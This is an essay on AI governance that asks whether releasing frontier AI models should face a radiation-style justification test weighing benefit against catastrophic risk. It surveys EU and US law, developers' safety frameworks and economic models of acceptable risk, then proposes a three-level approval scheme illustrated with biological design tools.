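Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, they promise to continue with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must explain how they will decide this, define measurable levels of risk, and leave a safety margin. They must also give the EU's AI Office their reasons for proceeding, but the code does not require them to show a benefit.

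The developer chooses the criteria and makes the first decision, but the European Commission can overrule it. If a company does not comply, or a model raises serious concerns, the AI Act lets the Commission demand safeguards or require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The American laws below give no public authority the power to refuse a model. The Commission would still be judging compliance and risk, so it would have no grounds to act against a safe model for being useless.

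The Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Article 9(5) requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "judged to be acceptable", as Koessler and colleagues note. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review, lawmakers have postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

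For some uses, European lawmakers have already decided. Article 5 of the Act bans, among other things:

- manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment;
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
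- inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The National Law Review reports that further bans, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026.

This list works much like ICRP's list of exposures deemed unjustified. A company that wants to monitor its employees' emotions cannot defend the practice by showing that productivity rises. Like ICRP's list, it makes exceptions for purposes that lawmakers consider more serious. But it mainly protects people's rights and dignity, and does not ban any class of model because of catastrophic AI risk.

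One of the exceptions requires something close to a full justification test. The Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets national governments permit it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system, and weigh this against the consequences for the rights of everyone affected. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The law therefore specifies the benefit, requires a comparison with not using the system, and normally leaves the decision to someone outside the police. This is possible because the use is narrow enough for a judge to see what the system is for.

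### State law in America

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The fine makes a developer's promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

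The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a justification test. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

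The word "unreasonable" could have made a model's benefits legally relevant. American courts have traditionally treated a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. A developer accused of breaking the original rule could have defended itself by showing its model's benefits, and a judge could have found them too small. It was also fair to object that this standard was uncertain, since a company would have had to guess before release how a court would later value its product. The final law requires developers to disclose more but does not require them to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

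OpenAI now wants Congress to go further. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules that would decide which models need scrutiny by how capable they are. The wording of the law would determine whether that scrutiny covered benefits as well as dangers.

| Policy or law | Must anyone show a benefit? | Who judges? | Compared with what? | Can the answer be no? |
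|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Yes, in periodic reports | Chief executive and policy officer, sometimes board and Trust | Absolute risk and rivals' systems | Yes, with no set consequence |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No | Company leaders | Required safeguards, adjustable for rivals | Yes, on risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | No, but Google's general principles mention it | A corporate governance body | Critical capability levels | Yes, on risk |
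| Meta's framework, 2025 | No | Company leaders | What existing tools allow | Yes, on risk |
| EU code of practice | No | Developer, overseen by the Commission | Developer's own risk criteria | Yes, on risk |
| EU ban on live facial recognition by police | Yes, to use an exception | Court or independent authority | Not using the system | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Nobody | None | No ban on deployment |

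### What researchers find missing

Koessler and colleagues explain how a developer could account for benefit without weighing it in each release decision. Whoever sets a risk threshold decides in advance the highest acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, considering what society gains by accepting that much risk. Each later decision needs only an estimate of the risk. In British nuclear regulation, for instance, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

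Their example for AI is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If such a weapon would kill a million people, the increase amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million for each death avoided, the figure used in the earlier example, the expected harm is $1 billion. A system that speeds up the development of several important medicines might be worth that harm, while a slightly better chatbot probably would not be. A single risk threshold for both systems has to assume some typical benefit.

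Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that many leading companies seemed to consider benefits as well as harms, but none appeared to have a clear limit on the harm it would accept. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They argued that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base a release decision on alone, and that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. In their view, regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, because the choice involves weighing harms and benefits to all of society.

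By the end of 2025 little had changed. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company that hasn't set an acceptable level of risk can't have considered benefits in setting it.

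Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. Many kept wide discretion over important decisions such as whether to pause development, and seven of the 12 made no commitment to internal audit. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

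There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that campaigns for stronger AI risk management, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author was also on their team. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which added the benefit determination. That addition might not have raised Anthropic's score much, because the four areas assessed were identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.

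*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that one international standard, ISO 31000, defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while another, Guide 51, considers only harm. The paper gives priority to the narrower definition because it is concerned with protecting people. This is reasonable for a study of safety, but it leaves the value of a system out of the analysis.

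The work of Ziosi and colleagues also helps explain why developers find benefit hard to assess. In established risk management, assessors first ask what a system is for, who will use it and in what conditions. The developer of a general-purpose model can answer only in broad terms, because customers will connect it to other software and find new uses. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organizations do not systematically list ways people might misuse their systems. V and Y are therefore both uncertain, because both depend on how people will use the model.

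Much of the work on safety cases for AI has a related weakness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize it for concentrating on the moment of release. In aerospace and nuclear engineering, a safety case covers a system from early design to retirement, and engineers make the system safe through decisions along the way. The paper argues that AI developers too often conclude that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. A developer that waits until a model is finished to assess it has already spent the money to build it, so the decision resembles the one ministers faced over the completed Sellafield MOX plant. Even a thorough safety case would not show whether the model was worth building.

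### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They want the ban to remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

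This would move the decision ahead of development and put the burden of proof on those who want to build. No law or company policy described above does both for a whole class of AI. The condition of public support would also take the decision away from developers. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

The statement still differs from a net-benefit test. It does not require supporters of superintelligence to show a benefit, though people would presumably want to know of one before giving their support. It also leaves out the harm of waiting. If superintelligence could safely cure major diseases, each year of delay would mean more deaths from them, and a decision-maker following ICRP's principle would have to weigh those deaths against the chance of catastrophe. The signatories could reply that a delay can be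 reversed, unlike extinction, which is a strong reason to demand more evidence of safety before going ahead.

The two conditions are also hard to apply. The statement does not specify how many scientists would have to agree, how anyone would measure public support, or which countries' publics would count for a technology that could affect every country. A government could turn the conditions into a workable rule, but it would have to make those choices itself.

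## Which parts of the test carry over to AI

A brief search found no published work that applies the radiation justification test to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection* (Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues, 2023) covers the reverse subject, how specialists can use machine learning to protect people from radiation. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, cited in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), come closer by calling for a move from transparency to justification, with developers accountable in advance. The comparison of the two fields, the dollar examples and the three-level test below are therefore inferences from the radiation record, and only the results credited to a named work are published findings.

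### Where the two fields differ

Radiation protection has a common unit of harm. A regulator can express the doses from a scanner and a reactor in sieverts and multiply both by the same risk coefficient to estimate the harm. AI developers measure what a model can do, such as how often it completes a hacking task, but they have no accepted way to convert the score into expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers could state cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, which would help them divide safety spending consistently. But they would still have to estimate the number of deaths.

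The radiation estimates are also in dispute. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while keeping exposure limits based on LNT, according to Nuclear News' *Democrats request information from NRC, Nieh over regulatory overhaul*. Scientists who disagree about low doses can use measured doses and decades of health records. AI forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to draw on, and must guess how attackers will behave and whether a future system will escape control. Their problem is more like estimating the chance of a reactor accident than the harm from a routine scan. But nuclear engineers can calculate part of that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

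Under LNT, a regulator can also judge one radiation source without knowing about the others, but the risk from an AI system can depend on which other systems are available. Suppose one model can design a dangerous virus and another can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Either model alone might add almost nothing to the risk, while the two together give a terrorist group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Both models pass if the regulator assesses each on its own. If the regulator instead assesses each against what is already available, it attributes the whole risk to the second model released, although both contribute. This second method is unfair to the later developer but better for everyone else, because it counts the combined risk. Interaction can also reduce risk, as when one model repairs software flaws before attackers can exploit them with another.

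A patient who accepts the risk of a scan usually gets the benefit too. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people in countries that never used the system, and extinction would prevent all future generations. *Generative AI as Digital Media* compares AI harms to public health harms, which companies may not count among their own costs. The ICRP deals with unequal shares of risk by capping each person's dose, but a cap on individual risk doesn't distinguish between many scattered deaths and a possible disaster with the same expected number of deaths.

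The two fields also differ in what people can undo. A regulator can shut down a reactor, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anybody can copy them and no authority can recall every copy. Radiation protection has had a similar problem on a small scale with the pendants, whose owners the Dutch authority could not count. An irreversible step should face a stricter test than its expected value suggests, because waiting lets people act later on better evidence.

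*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a related conclusion from European case law, arguing that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on selling AI products that could cause irreversible damage. Under this principle, a government may restrict a product when studies cannot settle whether it is dangerous but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materializes. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory.

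Finally, ICRP's test applies to a specific practice, such as generating electricity with a certain type of reactor. One general-purpose model may draft letters, write software and help design drugs for thousands of businesses. If the developer presents all of this as one practice, the value of the letters and software can outweigh the harm from a dangerous use that would fail the test on its own. But a regulator that treats every use as a separate practice will receive more applications than it can review.

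Ziosi and colleagues mention that NIST, the US standards institute, adapts its AI guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare through "use-case profiles". A workable practice for AI could similarly be one model with certain functions, offered to a certain class of users through a certain form of access.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a class of AI systems brings $500 billion a year in benefits, after all costs except the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, which is the value of 100 million deaths at the $10 million each used in earlier examples. If p is the probability of catastrophe in a year, the systems break even when:

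p × $1,000 trillion = $0.5 trillion

This gives a p of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 billion | +$499 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | +$490 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | +$400 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $500 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | −$500 billion |
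| 1 in 100 | $10 trillion | −$9.5 trillion |

An official applying the test as ICRP wrote it would mostly be choosing whose forecast to believe, because the result depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe. If the benefit were 20% smaller, the break-even probability would move only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500, whereas informed people could disagree about the actual probability by a factor of a thousand or more. Severity also matters, since a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would make the loss 80 times as large and lower the break-even probability by a factor of 80.

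The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from the benefit and finding the highest risk it can justify. A system worth $1 billion a year can justify a yearly risk of at most one in a million, so its developer would have to show that the risk is no higher. If the developer can't, a regulator can refuse the system without knowing the true probability, because the benefit is too small to justify the remaining uncertainty. The same evidence might be enough for a system worth $500 billion a year.

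If rivals would impose nine-tenths of the risk anyway, the systems add only a tenth of p, and the break-even total risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 200 a year. This is the strongest argument for judging developers by marginal risk. At a total risk of 1 in 1,000, refusing the systems would save $100 billion a year in expected losses but cost $500 billion in benefits, and nine-tenths of the risk would remain.

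But risk and benefit must be measured against the same baseline. If rivals would also supply nine-tenths of the benefit, the systems add only $50 billion a year and the break-even point returns to 1 in 2,000. A government also has less reason than a company to treat rivals' risk as unavoidable, because it can regulate every developer within its borders and negotiate with other governments about the rest. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure for a company that cannot influence its rivals, but a poor basis for a law that covers all of them.

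### What published models would accept

Economists and philosophers have calculated more carefully how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford University, asked in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of human extinction society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The figures here come from that working paper. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

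In the simpler of Jones's two models, running AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk. It pays to continue until:

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and tries extinction risks that he calls "completely made up". At a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10.

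How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

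Jones's second model has a single extinction risk when society adopts the AI, and gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk, because people soon have little use for more consumption. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does. Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises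 it to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

Jones doesn't claim to settle whether to stop AI. His models leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider the first much worse. He cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms are irreversible.

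The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. A 2025 correction reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher figures. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once,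 launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Average life expectancy rises for any risk x below about 97%, though Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk. The cut-off is so high because he assumes a very large benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the same formula would give a cut-off of 33%.

Bostrom also asks when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In his basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. For many parameter values, the best plan is then to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If safety tests are available, the best launch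 date depends on the results, with an earlier launch if the system passes and a later one if it fails.

These calculations include the harm of refusal, which ICRP's formula neglects. But Bostrom's simplest comparison, between superintelligence now and no superintelligence ever, omits the most important alternative, which is getting the same benefits more safely. He acknowledges that the best launch date could be considerably later if specialized AI or ordinary medicine produced effective anti-ageing treatments. By the standard that radiation protection applies to patients, only benefits that nobody could get more safely should count in favour of superintelligence.

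In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter complains that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems", and a reply apparently from Bostrom says that he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered. In his introduction to the forum version, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect the best timing.

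The objection about consent is the most serious for a justification test. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the ill and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so an average over everyone hides a conflict between them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than are best for humanity. If so, an executive acting rationally in his own interest could take a risk that is wrong for everyone else, which is a reason to let someone outside the company decide.

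### A benefit test, a risk ceiling or neither

The best argument for testing benefit first is that radiation authorities could refuse useless or replaceable products without putting a value on a human life. A dangerous AI system with little use could fail the same test before its developer paid to train it. But a large enough claim of benefit can outweigh almost any risk, as in Bostrom's 97% figure, so a benefit test also needs a limit on risk.

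A benefit test also differs from the licensing that some American leaders have supported. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of RAND told the US Senate they favored licenses for AI. A framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would make licenses depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A company could meet all these conditions without showing that its model would bring any benefit.

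*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) would go further on risk and require developers to show that they keep it below thresholds set by a regulator. There is a strong case for fixed thresholds. Nobody has to estimate the benefit of a general-purpose model, and Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance prevents companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and this limit does not depend on the benefit of the flight.

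A fixed threshold still permits pointless risks below it and forbids valuable ones above it. It also has to apply to the right quantity. At the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000, a catastrophe that killed 100 million of eight billion people would give each person a yearly risk of 1 in 160,000. That is well below the 1 in 10,000 that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public, so a limit on individual risk would allow it. AI regulators would do better with a limit that tightens as the number of deaths rises, and they could draw on the charts of frequency against fatalities used in other industries. A developer would still have to show a benefit for risks below that limit.

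Opponents of any approval requirement can argue that officials are bad at predicting how a general-purpose technology will be useful. A long review could delay a cure. Its cost would also be trivial for a large laboratory but serious for a start-up, so the requirement would entrench the companies it was meant to control. The British reactor process supports part of this argument, since it can take up to two years and has never led to a refusal. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power accumulate and cause a more dangerous jump when the pause ends.

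These are good reasons not to require approval for every AI product. Regulators could exempt most products by using training compute as an initial filter, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, and then examining only models with certain dangerous capabilities. Deadlines, approvals that cover a whole class and the absence of application fees would reduce but not remove the advantage of large companies. The argument against requiring approval is weakest for irreversible steps. A government cannot recall published weights, whereas it can correct a mistaken refusal a year later, though too late for the people whom the system would have saved in the meantime.

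### A three-level test

ICRP's three medical levels suggest a way to divide the decision. An AI version could work as follows:

| Level | Question | Who decides | What triggers a review | Automatic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or training project | Should anyone build this? | A minister with no role in promoting AI | Abilities beyond the forecast, or a safer route to the same benefit | Projects whose purpose is to create weapons of mass death |
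| Model for a class of uses and users | Who may use it, with which functions and what form of access? | A technical regulator | Broken safeguards, a serious incident or newly connected tools | Publishing weights when the risk may exceed the ceiling |
| Single deployment | Should this organization use it for this task? | A named person there, subject to outside audit | A change of purpose, users or connections | Uses outside the approved class |

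The minister should decide before the developer starts a large training run, so that money already spent does not weaken the test. Forecasts at that stage will be poor, so the minister will have to reconsider the decision if the model shows unexpected abilities. The minister's approval would also set the risk ceiling for the second level.

Most of the control should come from the first two levels. Doctors often choose the wrong scan even with guidelines and software to advise them, and thousands of organizations deciding on their own AI deployments would probably do no better. But decisions at the second level can limit what is available to these organizations, and audits can show where their judgement fails.

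Dividing the decision can leave risks uncontrolled. Feakins and colleagues criticize proposals for separate safety cases at different stages of AI development because the stages affect one another. A minister might approve a training project on the assumption that the regulator will control access, while the regulator assumes that training has removed the dangerous abilities. To prevent this, each approval would have to list the safeguards it relies on, and if any of them failed, the decision would return to the level above.

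### Biological design tools

Some AI models propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Koessler and colleagues note that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. At the first level, the minister would ask whether the project needs the model's most dangerous abilities. If developers could get most of the medical benefit without training the model on data from viruses that infect people, the minister should approve only a project that excludes that data.

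At the second level, the regulator would choose between access for vetted laboratories and open release of the weights. These yearly figures are invented, and again assume that a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion:

| | Vetted laboratories | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
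| Net benefit | $9.9 billion | $2 billion |

Open release passes ICRP's test because its net benefit is positive, but that benefit is $7.9 billion lower than the net benefit of vetted access. A regulator that considers only one application at a time could approve open release without noticing that vetted access is better. This is the strongest reason to add a comparison with alternatives to the test, as European law does for medical scans.

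Open release gives access to researchers in poorer countries who may have no institution to vouch for them, lets outsiders examine the model for faults, and makes science less dependent on one company. In the example these advantages are worth $2 billion a year, so open release would be the better choice only if it added less than 1 in 500,000 to the yearly risk. The added risk might be that small if equally capable models were already free to download, but then most of the $2 billion would disappear too. Because a regulator can widen access later but cannot withdraw published weights, vetted access should come first when the evidence is unclear.

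The third level would apply to a university laboratory that wants to redesign a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy. Its biosafety officer would check who will use the model, whether a less capable one would be enough, and how the laboratory will screen the sequences before making any DNA. If the laboratory later decided to work on a virus that spreads between people, it would need a new decision, even if the staff and model stayed the same.
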